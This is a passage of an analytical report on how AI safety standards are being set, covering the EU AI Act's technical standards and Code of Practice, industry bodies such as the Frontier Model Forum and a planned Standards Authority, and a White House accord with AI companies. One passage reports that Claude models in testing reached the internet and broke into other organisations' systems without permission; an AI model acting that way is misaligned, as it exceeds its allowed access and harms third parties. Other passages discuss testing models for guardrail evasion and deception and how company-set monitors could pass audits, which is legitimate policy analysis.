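The Commission was more closely involved than it usually is. It registered seven officials as observers with JTC 21. They attend meetings, explain the law and point out problems, but do not vote or write the text. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and criticized the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

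Hennessy and Mügge studied the Commission's involvement through more than fifty documents and ten off-the-record interviews. They distinguish hard control, such as the power to set legal conditions for the standards bodies, from soft control, such as persuasion, funding and advice. Formally, the Commission cannot interfere with the content of a standard once the bodies have accepted its request, but two of the standard setters interviewed indicated that officials had weighed in when drafts departed from the Act. Hennessy and Mügge treat this cautiously, because confidentiality made it difficult to confirm. They warn that using such powers too freely could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation, which appeals to industry because it is independent and works by consensus.

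The Commission's involvement may also have made agreement harder. Committees often use vague wording to win over reluctant members, but under the Commission's checklist, standards should leave no room for arbitrary choices and should include reproducible tests. The experts therefore have to agree on a draft that is precise enough for the Commission to list. This requirement probably slowed JTC 21, but it is also the main protection against a weak standard.

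### What EN 18286 requires

EN 18286 covers Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a documented quality management system. This includes procedures for designing and testing the system, managing data, monitoring the system after sale and reporting serious incidents, with particular staff accountable for them. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls the standard a fundamental step towards compliance, and notes that it applies to every sector and is part of a larger set of standards.

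A company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants could comply with Article 17 and still sell a bad tool. It would have to write down how it tests for errors and keep to its procedure, but the article does not limit how many good applicants the tool may reject. Responsible Care also required companies to manage a problem without requiring them to solve it.

The law requires procedures here, so a process standard is the right kind of document, and it would be unfair to conclude that the committee diluted it. Under the Commission's checklist, requirements should normally concern the product and not the company's competence or resources. The accuracy, robustness and data standards still have to set requirements of that kind, and weak wording would matter most in them. The quality management standard came out first, which suggests that it was easier to agree on how a company should organise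 itself than on how well its products should work.

Auditors and authorities will also find EN 18286 easier to use once the other standards exist. Until then, a provider can prove that it has a testing procedure without knowing what result the test should show.

### A deadline that gave way

Like the American grid's regulator, the Commission had set deadlines for the standards it wanted. NERC's board stepped in when its voters were about to miss a deadline, but when JTC 21 missed two, the Commission did not use its fallback of adopting common specifications. It told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. Its reluctance is understandable, because it would have had to settle the same difficult technical questions with fewer experts. But the fallback puts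 little pressure on a committee if nobody expects the Commission to use it.

At first, firms had good reason to want the standards on time. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 whether or not the standards were ready, and without standards every provider would have had to work out for itself what the Act required. Delaying the standards became more attractive once it looked likely to postpone the duties.

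The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have made this worse by tying the start of the duties to the standards. The duties would have applied six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, with final deadlines of December 2027 and August 2028. If compliance costs a company €2 million a year, delaying the standards by six months could have saved it €1 million. An expert whose objection caused a delay would then have saved their employer money, whether or not they meant to.

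The EU adopted the final dates without the link, so in theory companies no longer gain anything from delay, but they have seen the date move once and may expect it to move again. Nothing in the public record shows that anyone stalled on purpose, and the delay is easy to explain without that. The delay also put companies that had prepared for August 2026 at a disadvantage, because they now have to compete for longer with companies that had not.

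### The Code of Practice

For general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, the Act provided for a code of practice, because its duties for their developers began in August 2025, far too early for a standard to be ready. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, organised the drafting and appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Around a thousand participants, among them companies, academics and civil society groups, commented on successive drafts. The developers had no vote, but they had their own workshops with the chairs, which some campaign groups considered privileged access.

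The chairs began at the end of September 2024 and published the final text a little over nine months later, on 10 July 2025, which was still ten weeks after the Act's deadline. The Code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and one on safety and security for the most capable. Under the safety chapter, a developer must write a framework for managing severe risks, evaluate its models against that framework and report serious incidents.

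Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the 26 signatories of the Code on the Commission's list at the start of August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the list.

Companies can refuse to sign the Code because it is voluntary, but the Act still applies to them. Signatories can show that they meet the Act by following the Code, while a company that refuses, such as Meta, has to show it by other means and can expect more questions. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its power to fine these developers took effect on 2 August 2026, and there is little evidence yet of how it will use it. *EU starts to enforce AI Act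 rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act more widely on the same day.

Following a code also protects a developer less than following a listed standard does. According to the July 2026 amendment, codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve codes through a formal legal act, but the Commission can still assess a code as adequate, and developers may then rely on it.

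The largest single reason for the Code's speed was probably that its appointed chairs could settle an argument by writing the next draft, whereas JTC 21 had to find a consensus. But the Code was also somewhat easier to write. It applies to a small number of companies, and the chairs could build on safety frameworks that several of them had already published. JTC 21 was writing for thousands of providers in every industry, and its text had to be exact enough to shift the burden of proof in court.

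The EU also did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which were due to start three weeks after the chairs finished the text. A developer that refused to sign gained no extra time, so most of the leading ones probably found it easier to sign than to explain separately how they complied. Stricter rules might have made them less willing, and even these were too much for Meta, which refused to sign.

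Some of the Code is no more precise than the committee drafts that the Commission criticised. Commitment 8 calls for developers to assign four kinds of responsibility for severe risks within the company (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), to give the people concerned enough resources, and to promote a "healthy risk culture". In October 2026, fifteen months after the Code came out, the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret this commitment. The report concentrates on the four responsibilities, which it identifies as most in need of clarification, and provides a detailed checklist. Drafting the Code quickly had postponed part of the work, but companies had a text to follow in the meantime, which providers of high-risk systems mostly still lack.

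The Code was meant to serve until European standards for general-purpose models existed. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. If it does, the request will go to the same standards bodies, and a standard that took as long as EN 18286 would arrive no earlier than the end of 2029.

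## The standards bodies planned by frontier AI companies

Most of the companies that build the strongest general-purpose models are American, and they have begun to set up their own organizations. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded a consortium, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023. In 2026, three of the four began planning a second body with more authority, and six companies signed a safety agreement at the White House.

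### The Frontier Model Forum

Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024. The members pay for its staff, who work with the companies' specialists on papers about practical questions, such as how to test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. The Forum also helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research, and in 2025 its members agreed to tell each other about threats and weaknesses they discover.

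The Forum's publications are not binding. A company must show a commitment to safety to join, but a member that later ignored the papers would risk at most its membership, which it doesn't need in order to sell its models. The papers can still have some indirect influence, because they give engineers at rival companies a common vocabulary, and a later body can turn shared practices into rules.

### A FINRA for AI

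On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed something stronger in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He called for an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation. The federal government would oversee the new body, and industry would provide most of its funding.

The body would choose benchmarks and set a threshold on each. A model that met the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", and its maker would hand it over for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories to test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, whether it tried to get around its safety guardrails, and whether it showed signs of deception. Weaker models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Companies would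 take part voluntarily at first, but once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its maker could deploy it in the United States.

Hassabis wants the body to replace outdated tests regularly, perhaps every quarter. It would consult the companies on the first tests but eventually write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. In a serious situation, it could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

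An executive order in June had already created a voluntary government review of the same length. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Hassabis's second stage would add that authority.

His proposal doesn't say who would decide when the tests were ready to become compulsory. The Commission's original plan for postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties had a similar weakness, since anyone who could slow the standards could also postpone the duties. Companies that helped write the first tests would have some influence over when those tests became compulsory.

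The moving threshold creates a different problem. Suppose it is 80 points this year and 90 next year. A model that scores 85 needs a review if its maker releases it in December but not in January, although it is equally capable on both dates. Defenders may have fixed some weaknesses in the meantime, but probably not all of them. A fixed threshold would avoid this problem, but it would cover many more companies each year.

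### The executive order that stalled

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, preferred a federal agency. An agency could write rules without the companies' consent, but Congress would have to create it, and it would have to compete with AI companies for staff while paying government salaries.

The White House considered the FINRA model first. On 17 July, Bloomberg reported that officials were reviewing such a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Officials then drafted an executive order, but it stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration. A Chinese summary of the same story by 李, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes it to public opposition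 from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both accounts could be true, because officials who already disliked the order could point to the two chief executives' opposition.

Huang has argued that warnings of an AI catastrophe are unscientific and irresponsible. He may believe this, but his company also sells chips that a slowdown would leave unsold. Zuckerberg has questioned the need for new AI rules, and Meta earlier refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice.

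After the order stalled, the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that the three were working together on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

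Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the plan, so the details may change.

According to 李, the Authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, certify independent auditors, and spell out what companies must do to keep their existing voluntary safety promises. This goes well beyond the Forum's papers. If the Authority defined what the promise "we test our models for dangerous capabilities" requires, for example, outsiders could tell whether a company had kept it.

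The working group has not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members of the group think the Center lacks the resources for the job. The group has not settled how the Authority and the Center would divide the work. It also hasn't settled who may join the Authority or how membership would operate, and nobody has said how the Authority would enforce anything.

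The group has discussed politically influential people for chief executive, chair and other posts, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the model-testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The group had not yet approached some of the people on its list. Barnes and Christiano would bring rare expertise, but Christiano would need to give up his OpenAI role or stay out of decisions about the company.

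Three companies should find it easier to agree than a hundred, and these three have similar safety practices. The small groups behind USB and Bluetooth also settled their terms before inviting everyone else. But other manufacturers adopted USB because their products sold better with it, while a developer that adopts the Authority's rules will mostly take on costs. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, since companies and policymakers sometimes create organisations to answer public worries about risk. If the Authority starts as a voluntary body, it could remain one for decades, as NERC did.

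### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the six leaders as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Huang. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Forum, did not sign.

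Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control. They should monitor their models for dangerous capabilities, in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and make sure the models don't break into computer systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and then an independent auditor should do the same. A committee of independent directors should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

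Recent incidents prompted the passage about break-ins. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models, during testing, reached the internet and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents.

The accord creates no legal duties. House Speaker Mike Johnson described its commitments as voluntary, while Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But no company gained a right to inspect another. The nuclear operators that review each other's plants through INPO also share the cost of an accident, whereas AI companies share only a reputation. Amodei told reporters that the accord was just "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating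 ambition*).

The document set no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them all. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to hold a meeting of its independent board committee by then, according to the text quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The White House statement lists SpaceX where the accord had xAI.

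A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, because no date applies to the audit itself. The content of the audit is a bigger problem, because the company decides what its controls are intended to do. The auditor assesses whether they "are operating as intended", according to the text in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. If a company set its monitors to flag requests about nerve gas but not requests about viruses, and they reliably flagged the nerve gas requests, the auditor could truthfully report that the controls were operating as intended.

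A common standard would close this gap. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, but so far they have promised only "minimum internal standards", which suggests that each company will write its own. Responsible Care also began with self-assessment, and adding outside auditors later had no visible effect on its members' emissions.

A company that publishes its standards would take on somewhat more legal risk. Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, the state can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for violating its own published safety framework.

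### The task force

Trump put four officials in charge of the task force. The two who matter most for standards are the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who enforces antitrust and consumer protection law (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI. The period ends on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the companies are supposed to have their minimum standards, so members will have some idea of whether the companies met their first deadlines before the task force finishes. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that members have also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, which will cover "model control and accountability" as well as cybersecurity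 and biology.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that one official, Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to report hacks, breaches and other incidents to the government. The task force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate late reports, but their first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, so no new penalty backed this demand.

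### How the plans rate on the six features

The table applies the six features from the earlier comparison of standards bodies to the AI plans as they stood in early December 2026.

| Feature | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | Not at first, yes later | Undecided | No |
| Backstop | Undecided | Weak | Weak |
| No veto | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
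| Testable | Planned | Undecided | Partly |
| Outside checks | Yes | Planned | Partly |
| Limits on the regulated | Partly | Undecided | No |

The accord rates "partly" on testability because anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but its "robust" controls could mean almost anything. It rates "partly" on outside checks because each company picks and presumably pays its own auditor. The Authority's plan to certify auditors could help by making it harder for companies to choose an incompetent one.

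Both current plans are backed by only a weak threat of regulation. The signatories acknowledged that lawmakers might eventually turn the accord's measures into law. But *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day they signed it, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. In the five-firm example, a one-in-five chance of a 30-day rule persuaded the most reluctant company to accept a testing period of 10 days instead of 5. With a one-in-fifty chance, it would accept only 5.5 days.

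Meta and Nvidia reportedly opposed a regulator with federal backing and then signed the accord. The five-firm example predicts this, since the accord commits them to much less. Their signing doesn't prove that they weakened the text, because the administration also wanted light oversight.

### Who could shut a developer out

None of the plans has a gatekeeper yet. The obvious candidate is the federal government, which has already forced a company to withdraw models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October, describes these events. The forced withdrawal was a far harsher penalty than anything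 in the accord. But companies can only comply with rules they know about, and in early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework.

A standards body could publish the tests and the government could penalize companies that fail them. This arrangement would face the same legal limit on expulsions that FINRA faced in the Alpine case. If an AI standards body could keep models off the American market, a federal agency would probably need to review each refusal, and do so quickly, because a few months' delay can make a frontier model obsolete.

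The government is also a large customer and could buy only from developers that meet the Authority's standards, but its purchasing mandate did not save the OSI network standards. A government customer may also want fewer restrictions than the developer does. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. An appeals court upheld the label by 2 to 1 in September, and it still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

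Cloud providers look more like the browser makers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out the computers that many developers use to train and run their models, and they sell other companies' models to their own business customers. They could refuse to carry a model that lacked a certified audit. But a developer can choose its cloud, while a website can't choose its visitors' browsers and so needs a certificate that satisfies the strictest browser maker. If three clouds required 30, 10 and 0 days of testing, a developer that only needed computers could use the third. It would have to meet the 30-day rule only if it wanted to reach the first cloud's customers.

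The cloud companies also have reasons not to be strict. Google sells its own models, Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. They would lose revenue by removing a popular model, while a browser maker loses almost nothing by dropping a certificate issuer. Meta, Google and xAI also train models in their own data centres, where no outside cloud company can refuse them service.

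Insurers have less power than either, because a developer can operate without catastrophe insurance. They could become gatekeepers only if a legislature required it, as Congress did for nuclear plants.

Apple and Google control which apps people can easily install on their phones, so they could hurt a company with a popular chatbot. They have much less influence over business customers who connect to a model directly, or over anyone who uses a website. App stores examine the app and not the model behind it, so they would have to rely on another organisation's tests, and Google would again be judging its rivals.

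Nvidia may have the most power in theory, since most developers depend on its chips. But using that power would mean refusing to sell to its best customers, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has shown no interest in doing that.

### Who pays and who decides

In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy raise five questions about a body like FINRA for AI. Nguyen is a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, Tabassi is a former adviser at the federal standards institute, and Duffy is a technology policy specialist. They support the general idea and think the government should settle these questions now.

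Their first question is about independence. They compare industry funding to the credit-rating business, in which bond issuers paid for the ratings, and which lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA limits this problem with a public majority on its board, though they note that public members' own conflicts of interest can shift a board's priorities over time. They would use only non-industry money to define "safe" and "tested", but AI companies could still pay for shared testing tools through an engineering group such as MLCommons.

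Hassabis would presumably reply that the body needs industry money to afford computers and scarce experts. This is a good argument for the testing, which is expensive, but a weaker one for writing the definitions, which needs only a small staff, so the proposed split looks workable. A voluntary body also depends on its funders more than FINRA does. If three companies paid equal shares and one left, the body would lose a third of its budget, whereas a broker that leaves FINRA generally has to stop dealing with the public.

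The second question concerns national security. Tests for cyberattack skills may uncover real methods of attack, and a body with early access to every leading model would be a major target for spies. It would therefore have to keep some results secret, which would make its work harder for outsiders to check, as is the case with INPO. It could at least publish whether each model passed and what the body did about any that failed.

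The paper also expresses doubt that other countries would accept an American body funded by industry. Stan notes that in late September the EU and 21 national governments asked for international supervision of frontier models. Hassabis presents the American body as a first step towards shared international standards. In the meantime, a company that had signed the EU's Code would have two sets of commitments, and it could press for the milder version in both places.

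The fourth question is about access and staff. Outside testers can now examine a model only if the company agrees, and they work under a confidentiality agreement for one release at a time. A voluntary review would not change this, and a company with something to hide could skip it. Most people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that make them.

Finally, the authors warn that there is no settled science of testing these models. Models become too capable for existing benchmarks, and a certificate covers a system only as it was when tested, though its maker may keep changing it. Quarterly updates and secret tests would help with the first problem but would do little about the second unless the body repeated its tests after each significant change.

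### Smaller, open and absent developers

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote on 13 September that the leading American companies were forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes "who writes them" and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with those companies, and strict rules could raise its costs more than theirs. Hassabis's exemption for weaker models addresses part of the complaint, since a company below the threshold would have no compliance costs. It doesn't address who writes the rules, because a small company that reached the threshold later would face tests that its larger rivals had helped to design.

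Hassabis would have companies work with the body to fix critical weaknesses after release. OpenAI can change a model on its own servers, but open-weight developers, which let anyone download their models, can't change the copies people already have. A body that demanded such fixes could in effect ban open release. Supporters of strict testing would instead conclude that an open model needs a more careful review because nobody can recall it. Both arguments are sound, and they make testing before release more important for open models than for closed ones.

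According to 李, Meta and many open-source developers will probably be outside the Authority's first round of assessments, though their later models could be covered. Excluding them at first would make the launch easier, but it would leave out developers whose releases cannot be recalled. Hassabis would apply his framework to models from any country, open or closed. Without a federal rule, the Authority cannot make a Chinese developer do anything, and even with one, people could still download that developer's models from servers abroad.

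If a standards body's members delay a release by 30 days for testing, companies outside the body gain 30 days on them. The members might accept this for a while if customers preferred tested models. If customers didn't care, the members would have a growing reason to test less or leave.

### Antitrust

On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors when they publicly supported slowing AI development. The Associated Press reported the suit in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Six days earlier Amodei had called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Hassabis had supported him.

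The leaders' public statements of the same opinion are not in themselves an agreement to act together, because each leader might have reached that opinion alone. The subscribers would have to show that the companies made a deal. Three of the four defendants were planning a standards body at the time, which proves that they were talking to each other. But talking about testing is very different from promising to build models more slowly.

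The antitrust risk depends on what the body does. Common rules for testing and incident reports resemble ordinary standards work, which courts usually judge by weighing its benefits against its harm to competition. Coordinating a slowdown, which Hassabis suggested the body might do, would be much riskier, since customers could describe it as rivals agreeing to limit what they sell. The Authority has not yet settled its membership rules, so it is unclear whether it would qualify for the 2004 law that reduces liability for standards organisations, and that law would not cover its members in any case.

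Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). The Federal Trade Commission is well placed to give that guidance because its chairman is helping to lead the task force, but guidance would not stop private customers from suing.

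Federal oversight could protect the companies better. In 1975, the Supreme Court held in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* that brokers' fixed commission rates were immune from antitrust claims because Congress had given the Securities and Exchange Commission power over those rates. An AI body under a federal regulator might get similar protection for the rules the regulator approved. The Authority's founders first wanted federal oversight, and by going ahead without it they have also given up that defence.
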